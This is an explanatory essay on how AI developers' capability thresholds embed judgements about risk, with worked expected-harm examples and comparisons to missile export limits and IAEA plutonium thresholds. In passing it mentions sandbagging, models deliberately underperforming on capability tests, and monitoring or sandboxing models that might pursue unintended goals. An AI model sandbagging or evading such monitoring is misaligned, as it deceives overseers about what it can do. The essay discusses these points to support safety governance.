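# What AI Capability Thresholds Assume About Risk

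## What is a capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which the developer's safety policy calls for further safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish their thresholds in a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models, generally called a frontier safety framework. One threshold might be the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Another might be the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. If tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, the developer is supposed to strengthen its protections before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further.

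Developers began writing these policies voluntarily in 2023. The policies have since served as a foundation for laws including California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Researchers disagree about how much a developer must believe about the likelihood of harm, its severity and the strength of safeguards before it can set a threshold.

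### Risk, uplift and safeguards

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Any developer that releases a model accepts some risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon using the system's instructions. A developer's risk tolerance is the level of risk it accepts, even if it has never quantified that level.

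A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, and other industries often express theirs in numbers. In American aviation, as Koessler and colleagues note, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For AI, they sketch a limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. A capability threshold sets neither limit. It describes something a model can do, without directly specifying how often anyone would do it or with what result.

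Developers indicate the severity of harm they have in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, but gives no figure.

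In misuse, a person uses a model to cause harm. Uplift is how much using the model increases that person's ability to do something harmful, and it only makes sense relative to a baseline. For its lower biological and chemical threshold, OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds.

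Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the world without that model. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a new model helps a novice much more than the tools of 2021 did, but several rival models already on sale help just as much. The new model adds considerable risk relative to 2021 but very little relative to the current market. Anthropic takes the market into account, using "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower once one allows for the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

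A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe. Many safeguards act on the conversation, such as classifiers, which are models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Developers also restrict who can use certain functions, watch for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model without the other protections. They also need safeguards against the model itself, such as monitoring its actions and confining it to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), in case it pursues goals they did not intend.

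Finally, a capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. It may be a set of expert questions, a simulated network to attack, or a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. A model may do poorly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low (Anthropic, 2026). A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Where that is a concern, OpenAI plans either to find a test that overcomes it or to use a conservative upper bound on the model's true ability.

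### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An area qualifies only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm, the harm must be severe in the sense above, and evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm must exist or be feasible to build. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. Finally, its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

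OpenAI defines two levels within each area. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", meaning that the danger already exists and the model makes it considerably worse. Critical capabilities present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector" for severe harm, one with no ready precedent.

In practice, the High and Critical levels differ in when safeguards must be ready. A model at the High level needs security controls during development, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical level also needs those safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The general definitions contain no probabilities, and use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "sufficiently" where a risk threshold would use numbers. Testers use more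 concrete descriptions for each area, covered in later sections, to decide what to look for.

### One model's path through a framework

Developers follow much the same basic sequence. Staff describe how a capability could lead to harm, choose a level of capability that would worry them, and design tests for it. They run the tests on a new model and compare the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, they check whether the safeguards meet the required standard, and then someone with authority decides whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the level and type of safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

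OpenAI went through much of this publicly with its model Astra in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on its latest evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in cybersecurity. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold because, given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical in any area.

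The 2025 framework contained no standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI had promised only to halt further development until it had specified one, so it had to set out what Critical capability required at about the same time as it made the designation. Its September post covers resistance to cyber abuse, alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend) and monitoring of the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

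A safety review can also lead a company to hold a model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. By then OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident that the model is aligned. It considers training without live internet access the responsible approach.

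Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each threat, it estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, discusses whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold, and explains whether the benefits justify going ahead. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. If a marginal risk argument plays a major part in their decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

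Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold often takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version then in force, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In the current policy, one way to meet the threshold is for AI's own contribution to research to double the pace of AI progress, and it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling.

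That wording mattered in practice. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Outsiders with good access can also read the evidence differently from the developer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

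### Why developers chose capabilities

Nobody can yet reliably measure the risk from an AI model, even though risk is the underlying concern. To estimate the probability that a model contributes to a biological attack, analysts would need to know how many people would try, how many would choose this model, where they would fail without it, and how often safeguards would stop them. Analysts in other industries can draw on accident records, but there are no such records for harms that have never happened, and OpenAI acknowledges that some safeguards have to guard against harms of this kind.

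By contrast, developers can test a model's capabilities in their own laboratories before deciding whether to release it. Koessler and colleagues describe capabilities as a proxy for risk, meaning a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. They consider capabilities a better proxy than the computing power used in training, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. They think risk thresholds would in theory be the ideal trigger for extra safeguards, but that risk estimates are too unreliable for companies to depend on yet.

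Ease of measurement also affects which dangers get a threshold. Measurability is one of OpenAI's five criteria, so OpenAI puts some worrying abilities that it cannot yet test rigorously into separate "research categories", which it studies without setting High and Critical levels.

Governments let developers choose what kind of threshold to use. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to set out thresholds at which severe risks from a model "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Koessler and colleagues report that the text allowed companies to define these thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which the model is used, or other relevant factors, so a company could have complied by setting a numerical risk threshold. Developers mostly chose capabilities, and when Koessler and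 colleagues wrote later that year, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

Capabilities can be hard to measure, even if they are easier to test than risk. OpenAI has recently proposed that developers use common capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's preferred starting point is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, combined with other evaluations. According to the same account, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between AI laboratories and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also less directly related to any particular harm than a test of, say, laboratory skills.

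### The versions in force in December 2026

Anthropic's policy appears to stand at version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth text in under five months. The first version, from September 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI recounts. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Since then the company has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other developers do not. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still commits to delay in some circumstances, for instance if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, sees clear evidence that no competitor is close, and cannot yet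 make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Among the smaller revisions, version 3.1 clarified the threshold for automated AI research and version 3.3 revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons.

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, which are different from OpenAI's Critical level.

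Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a successor by the start of December. In May OpenAI (2026) released a companion document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while stating that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The companion includes a section on how the company determines whether a risk is acceptable, and sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. OpenAI announced the stage-by-stage reviews of November in a separate post, which also introduced a requirement for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use).

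## Does every capability threshold contain a judgement about risk?

Capability thresholds rarely mention probabilities, but some researchers think that developers who set them take a view on likelihood anyway. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed early thresholds from industry, academia, government institutes and regulators. They concluded that capability evaluations do not necessarily replace estimates of risk, and "can encode risk tolerances in more implicit ways".

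### Three claims behind a threshold

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Models below it get ordinary safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests. Models above it also get classifiers on every conversation and tighter protection of the weights. A developer that adopts this policy, and means it, commits itself to three claims:

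1. Below the threshold, ordinary safeguards are enough.
2. Above the threshold, ordinary safeguards are not enough.
3. Above the threshold, with the extra safeguards in place, the risk is acceptable again.

The industry describes its own practice similarly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), which surveys practice at member companies including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, distinguishes two types of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer added no safeguards. This corresponds to the first two claims. An "acceptable deployment threshold" is the test the model must then pass with its safeguards in place, and corresponds to the third.

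All three claims are about whether safeguards are enough, and judging that requires at least a rough view of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how well the safeguards work. For example, a model that could help make a biological weapon would need no extra safeguards if nobody wanted to use such a weapon, if it could hurt only its maker, or if ordinary refusals already stopped every attacker.

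They also need a standard for how much mitigation is enough. According to the Forum, Microsoft asks whether its mitigations "effectively reduce potential harms", and Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks". Two people who agree on every fact about a model could still disagree about whether the mitigation was appropriate if one is willing to accept more risk than the other.

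A developer with a threshold makes the three claims. These claims depend on likelihood, severity and the strength of safeguards, and "enough" implies a risk tolerance. The developer must therefore have made all of these judgements, whether or not it has published them.

The second claim is too strong as stated. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, to allow for errors in estimating risk and in judging safeguards. A developer that follows this advice believes only that it can no longer be confident in ordinary safeguards once a model reaches the threshold, not that they fail at that point. The Frontier Model Forum similarly treats crossing a threshold as entering a phase of heightened risk, in which stricter assessment and stronger protection are "potentially warranted".

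### Expected harm as a formula

For misuse, a simple formula combines the three judgements:

> expected harm per year = attempts per year × added probability of success × harm per success

In symbols, R = N × Δp × H. N is the number of times a year that someone attempts the attack. Δp is the amount by which the model raises each attempt's probability of success. Δp rises with the model's capability and falls with safeguards. H is the harm each successful attempt causes.

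If T is the expected yearly harm that the developer will tolerate, the threshold is the level of capability at which

> N × Δp (with ordinary safeguards) × H = T

Expected harm is less than T below that level and more than T above it, until extra safeguards bring Δp back down. If capability keeps rising, expected harm will reach T again despite these safeguards, and the developer will then need another threshold and stronger safeguards.

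If there are ten attempts a year and a model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the model adds 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one per century. If each attack kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If each kills 100,000, it is 1,000 deaths a year. In almost every year the model would cause no deaths, so nobody could check the estimate against a few years' experience.

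Now suppose that the developer tolerates 100 expected deaths a year, and that its next model would add a full percentage point to the chance of success. At 10,000 deaths per attack, the expected harm would be 1,000 deaths a year. For the third claim to be true, the extra safeguards would have to remove at least 90% of the added chance of success. A developer that releases the model because its safeguards are "sufficient" is assuming a reduction of about that size, even if its staff have never calculated it.

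The formula leaves out several complications. N and H can also rise with capability, since a more capable model might attract more attackers or help them choose a deadlier weapon. If the danger is a model acting against its developer's wishes, there is no attacker, and N has to stand for the model's opportunities to cause harm. The formula also treats one attack per century that kills 10,000 people as equivalent to 100 deaths every year, though regulators often distinguish between the two. Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds for fatalities commonly consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, which lets a regulator set a separate limit on the frequency of very large accidents. Accounting for any of these complications would require the developer to make more judgements.

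Some of the quantities can change while the model stays the same. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and on how well prepared society is. If attempts double to 20 a year, a developer that wants to stay at 100 expected deaths must halve the added chance of success it allows, from 0.1 to 0.05 percentage points. A developer that keeps the same threshold for years in effect assumes that attackers have not gained on defenders. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of OpenAI's framework dates to 2023, and that when the company announced the rewrite, its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in the framework.

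### One threshold fits many tolerances

If every threshold reflects a risk tolerance, it is tempting to try to work out the tolerance from the threshold. A threshold alone does not contain enough information. Suppose an outside observer somehow knows that a developer's threshold corresponds to an added chance of success of exactly 0.1 percentage points, which is already more than developers usually publish. The observer still has to supply the other numbers:

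| Attempts per year | Deaths per success | Expected deaths per year at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The threshold is the same in every row, but the tolerance varies by a factor of 1,000.

Developers with the same tolerance for risk can also set different thresholds. Suppose two developers each accept 100 expected deaths a year from ten attempts. One expects a successful attack to kill 10,000 people, so it allows the chance of success to rise by 0.1 percentage points. The other expects 100,000 deaths, so it allows a rise of only 0.01 percentage points. The second developer's limit is stricter because it expects a deadlier attack, not because it tolerates less risk.

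Safety margins create the same problem. A developer might tolerate 100 expected deaths but set its threshold ten times lower to allow for mistakes. It would then look to outsiders like a developer that tolerates ten deaths.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gave OpenAI partial credit for its published definition of severe harm, but only 16% overall for setting a risk tolerance. It faults OpenAI for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to the definition, and for not specifying how many thousands of people the definition refers to. It treats the Critical threshold as an implicit description of unacceptable risk, and recommends setting a separate maximum level of risk, ideally in terms of probability and severity.

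An observer also cannot assume that the developer shares some conventional tolerance for risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, under Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels.

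Even a single developer may not have a consistent tolerance for risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that a developer can inadvertently set capability thresholds at different levels of risk in different areas, such as autonomy and persuasion. It would then spend too much on safety in one area and too little in another. The risks could differ even if both thresholds had the same name, such as "High".

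It also matters whether the tolerance applies to each model or to all of them together. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for the problem of many models each adding a little risk without crossing a threshold. Suppose each of ten models raises the chance that an attempted attack succeeds by 0.1 percentage points over the model before it. With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per successful attack, each release adds 100 expected deaths a year, and together they add 1,000. A developer will find the full increase if it uses a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, but only the most recent 100 if it compares each model with the latest one on the market.

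### Thresholds chosen for other reasons

The argument so far depends on developers thinking about risk when they set thresholds. But they may choose a threshold for other reasons, for example because they can measure it, because they can meet it, or because other companies will agree to it.

OpenAI's recent proposal to base common capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, is a good example of choosing thresholds for their measurability. InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, want limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Perplexity does not indicate how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die. It is appealing because it might give the industry a common scale, although InfoCom notes that third parties cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because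 they come from the company's internal code.

But measurability explains only the choice of scale, and someone still has to decide where on it the limit goes. Under OpenAI's proposal, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a limit, and the industry could move the limits as confidence in safety techniques grew. Both ideas require a judgement about how much protection is enough. For the first limit, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on whether developers can still monitor how their models work, because it finds that monitoring gets harder as capabilities increase. So OpenAI has a danger in mind, even if it has not published an estimate of it.

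Experts from AI companies, governments and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed thresholds at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. According to the OECD's account, they thought thresholds were useful when someone could test whether a model had reached them. They also acknowledged that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which involves value judgements. Several found it difficult to translate between risk and capability thresholds, which suggests that developers do not always derive one from the other.

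Some thresholds involve much weaker judgements than the argument requires. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Koessler and colleagues recommend using this kind of threshold only as an initial filter to identify models for further scrutiny and some basic precautions. A regulator that uses it this way only has to think that the larger models are more worth examining, not that models below the line are safe enough to release or that models above it are too dangerous. The three claims apply only when a threshold determines which safeguards a model needs, as it does in frontier safety frameworks.

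The objection about achievability is harder to answer. A developer might require the best safeguards its engineers can build, without deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues list several existing ways of accepting risk without a fixed limit, including using the "best available technology" and reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the second rule, an operator must keep adding protections until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it needs some idea of how much each protection reduces the risk. An operator following the first rule can install the best equipment on the market without knowing how much risk is left.

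This is a gap in the argument, because a developer can accept a risk without comparing it with any tolerance. The word "enough" therefore does not always imply a numerical limit. However, many industries that use the "reasonably practicable" rule also set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Without an upper limit, a developer would go ahead with its best available safeguards even if they barely worked.

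A threshold reached by agreement may not reflect anyone's beliefs about risk. Suppose that three companies would allow increases in an attacker's chance of success of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percentage points, and that they compromise on 0.05, which matches none of their views. Executives within a company can also agree on a threshold without agreeing about the risk. One may support it because she thinks attacks will be rare, and another because he thinks the safeguards are strong.

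These objections show that a threshold is poor evidence of what a developer believes, but not that the developer avoids accepting a risk. A town council may choose a speed limit of 30 because drivers are used to multiples of ten, but it still accepts the crashes that happen at 30, even if no councillor has asked how many there will be.

### Possible harm and likely harm

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies setting thresholds seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, rather than how likely it was to do so. At least one company, Anthropic, planned to consider likelihood in future.

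The criticism has continued beyond the first generation of frameworks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) discusses frameworks from OpenAI and Meta that connect capabilities to general descriptions of harm. It argues that this approach mainly captures whether harm is possible and often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are. According to the paper, this makes it harder for developers to justify their safeguards and decide how strong to make them. The Frontier Model Forum tells developers that a risk can be credible even if it is unlikely, and that some unlikely scenarios belong in a framework because they would be catastrophic.

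A developer that has considered only whether harm is possible knows that Δp is greater than zero and that H is large. It may have no estimate of N and may not know whether the model adds 0.001 or 10 percentage points to the chance of success. The original argument wrongly implies that this developer has judged how likely the harm is.

Koessler and colleagues worry that ignoring likelihood makes thresholds too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm. Malicious actors might not have access to the model, for instance, or society might improve its defences. Ignoring likelihood could also make thresholds too lax. If a model raised online criminals' chance of success by only 0.01 percentage points, and they made a million attempts a year, it would cause 100 extra successful crimes. At $10 million each, the damage would come to $1 billion a year. A developer looking for a single catastrophic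 event could miss this harm.

One could reply that the developer has still made a crude judgement about likelihood. If models become more helpful gradually, a novice with a model slightly below the threshold is almost as likely to succeed as a novice with a model slightly above it. A developer that adds safeguards only above the threshold is treating the first novice's chances as low enough to ignore. The reply fails if a capability removes the last obstacle to an attack, because the attack then goes from impossible to possible at the threshold. Even where the reply works, it shows only that the developer thought the risk below the threshold was not worth acting on, which is much vaguer than a probability.

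### Believing a risk is acceptable and acting as if it were

A developer can act as if a risk were acceptable without having concluded that it is. It may have copied another company's threshold or never asked the question. If it did consider the risk and conclude that it was acceptable, there should be some evidence of this, such as a risk model, an estimate or a record of the discussion.

The Frontier Model Forum's survey suggests that a company can set a capability threshold without having settled how much risk is acceptable. By June 2025 every member of the Forum had a framework for deciding when it could deploy a powerful model. But the Forum still listed "What level of frontier AI risk is acceptable?" among the questions that needed work, and suggested that society as a whole would have to answer it.

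A developer can also keep a threshold despite its own risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose estimates suggest that one of its thresholds allows too much risk. The company might leave the threshold unchanged because the capability has large benefits, in which case it has decided that they justify a higher risk. It might also do so because it has good reasons to distrust the estimates, and then it has not decided what the risk is.

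OpenAI acted as if its model Astra might have crossed a capability threshold before concluding that it had. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when the company tightened security around Astra in August 2026, it paused any work on the model that did not meet its stricter requirements, although it had not yet classified the model as Critical. OpenAI had taken the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology.

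Acting early can make sense, but it also requires a judgement about risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model adds 1 percentage point to an attacker's chance of success, and an 80% chance that it adds only 0.05. On average it adds 0.24 points. With ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per successful attack, the expected toll is 240 deaths a year, so a developer that tolerates 100 should act now. If the chance of the worse case were only 1%, the expected toll would be about 60, and the same developer could wait. OpenAI said that it could not "rule out" the Critical level, but a developer could use those words at 20% or at 1%. How likely the worse case must be before a developer applies safeguards is part of its risk tolerance, just as the threshold is.

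A developer may also publish a threshold that it does not intend to follow alone. The Frontier Model Forum quotes Google as describing some of its mitigations as recommendations "for the industry collectively", which would have much less social value unless other companies adopted them. Anthropic's recommendations to the industry have a similar status. Such a threshold may accurately describe what the company thinks everyone should do. An observer who wants to know what risk the company accepts for itself would have to look at what it does when a model crosses the threshold and its competitors have not adopted the safeguards.

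The argument therefore fails as a claim about what developers believe, because they can set thresholds without estimating how likely harm is, and sometimes without deciding how much risk would be too much. It still holds for their actions, since a developer that uses a threshold to choose its safeguards accepts whatever risk is left, including any risk it has not estimated.

That at least rules out some combinations of views, although almost any decision looks acceptable if one assumes a low enough risk or a high enough tolerance. If a developer expects ten attempts a year and 10,000 deaths per successful attack, and allows an added chance of success of 0.1 percentage points, it is accepting 100 additional expected deaths a year. It cannot consistently claim to tolerate no more than 50. It has to revise one of its estimates, strengthen its safeguards, lower its threshold or admit to a higher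 tolerance. The developer can check for this inconsistency privately, but outsiders can do so only if it publishes its estimates. It can also avoid the inconsistency by choosing a tolerance first and deriving the threshold from it. Even if the developer argues that the estimates are too uncertain to be worth stating, it is still accepting the risk.

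## What did earlier control lists assume about risk?

Governments relied on proxies for risk long before AI developers did. To slow the spread of missiles, bomb materials, pathogens and fast computers, officials restricted whatever exceeded a measurable limit or appeared on a list. They rarely estimated the probability of an attack. Some of these limits have lasted about forty years, but officials had to rewrite one of the most recent after twelve months.

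### 300 kilometres and 500 kilograms

In April 1987, the G7 countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement to restrict exports of missiles and the technology for making them. It now has 35 member countries. According to the MTCR's summary, the strictest rules cover complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Members should almost never export these systems, whatever the buyer wants them for, and must never export factories for making them. Members decide case by case on less sensitive items, including missiles that can fly 300 km with a lighter load.

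The figures go back to a US Defense Department working group that met on 3 June 1983. According to Speier (1995), an official who helped design and negotiate the Missile Technology Control Regime, the group wanted to control missiles that could deliver a nuclear weapon, and tentatively defined them by payload, range and accuracy. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* reprints the passage from his *The Missile Technology Control Regime*.

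The payload figure came from a staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who estimated that the lightest nuclear payload countries of concern were likely to develop in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. For range, the group looked at Korea, the most compact region to which such missiles might spread. A military planner there would want to keep launchers well behind the front line and hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km. For accuracy, the group chose 10 km, because a 20-kiloton bomb that missed a spread-out city by more than that would do significantly less damage.

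All three figures describe what an attacker would need to succeed, not how likely a country was to buy a missile, build a warhead and use it. The officials left out the number of attempts, which is part of the formula in the previous section. They considered likelihood only when deciding which countries to worry about.

Of the two surviving figures, the range limit was more cautious. The group based it on the smallest theatre it could think of, so that it would be low enough for almost anywhere else. The payload limit was slightly above the bottom of Livermore's estimate, so a missile that could carry 480 kg could have delivered the lightest warheads in that estimate and still escaped the strictest controls.

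The limits were also chosen partly for convenience. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) cites a Canadian government release that gave much the same reasons for both numbers, but also described 300 km as a workable and achievable basis for international controls. The limits suited the problem at the time well. According to CSIS, the Soviet-designed Scud was the only complete ballistic missile in 1987 that exceeded them and had spread widely.

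The 1983 reasoning applied only to nuclear warheads, and chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter. Ozga reports that the members extended the guidelines to cover these weapons in January 1993 (the regime dates the change to 1992). An exporting government should now presume against selling a missile of any size if it judges that the buyer intends it for weapons of mass destruction. In 2003 the members required one another to have "catch-all" controls, which cover even unlisted items when the buyer may want them for this purpose. Both times, they kept the original numbers and added a judgement about the buyer's intentions.

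The definition no longer includes accuracy, only range and payload. This omission matters much more for conventional weapons than for nuclear ones. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Iskander-E*, Russia designed the Iskander-E export missile with a range of 280 km to stay under the limit, and the missile has an accuracy of 30 to 70 metres. A missile that accurate can destroy a particular building with ordinary explosives, a danger the 1983 group was not trying to measure.

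Like the Iskander-E, the BrahMos, a cruise missile made by an Indian-Russian joint venture, was just below the line. Its maximum range was 290 km, as Shukla reports in *India tests BrahMos cruise missile at MTCR-busting range of 400 km*. South Asian Voices describes an extension to 450 km after India joined the regime in 2016. The limit did some good, even though staying just below it looks like evasion. Until India joined, its missile had a much shorter range than its engineers could have achieved with Russian help.

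The rules also treated many large surveillance drones like nuclear-capable missiles, because these drones can carry 500 kg for 300 km. Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, complained in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the 1980s benchmark "has not fared well in recent years". In 2020 the United States moved drones that fly slower than 800 km per hour out of the strictest category. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the US government decided to review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. The United States made these changes by reinterpreting the regime's limits, which remained the same.

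CSIS wants the United States to go much further and adopt a presumption in favour of missile sales to close allies. Its argument is partly strategic and partly that missile programmes have become a weaker sign of nuclear ambitions. For many years a ballistic missile programme was the best single sign that a country wanted nuclear weapons, because only a large warhead could make up for poor guidance. Now that guidance is cheap, many countries want missiles for conventional war. CSIS still credits the regime with stopping or reversing Scud-like programmes in countries including Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. The United States also had motives other than risk for relaxing the rules. Kuramitsu quotes an official who wanted the country to become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China".

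### A significant quantity of plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. It plans its inspections using a threshold called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, lists the current values as 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the uranium is that isotope. For less enriched uranium, which needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, the value is 75 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for material that a bomb-maker would unavoidably lose in processing, so Moore points out that it is wrong to describe them, as people often do, as the minimum needed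 for a bomb.

The thresholds also depend on who is assumed to be building the bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium instead of 8 kg entirely because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the agency's advisory group spent several years trying to quantify the goal of safeguards. The group identified four quantities: how much material mattered, how quickly inspectors should detect a loss, how likely detection should be, and how often they could tolerate a false alarm. In 1977 it proposed values for all four, but only as provisional guidelines. The uranium figures in the agency's 1980 glossary are still in use.

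Cost may be one reason the 8 kg figure has survived. Inspectors have to visit often enough that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits. If an insider could remove 2 kg of plutonium a month from a plant, inspectors would have to come every four months under an 8 kg limit and every two months under a 4 kg limit. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require about twice as many inspections, for an agency that is chronically short of money. Member states would therefore be arguing about budgets as well as physics, so the figure's survival is weak evidence that it is right.

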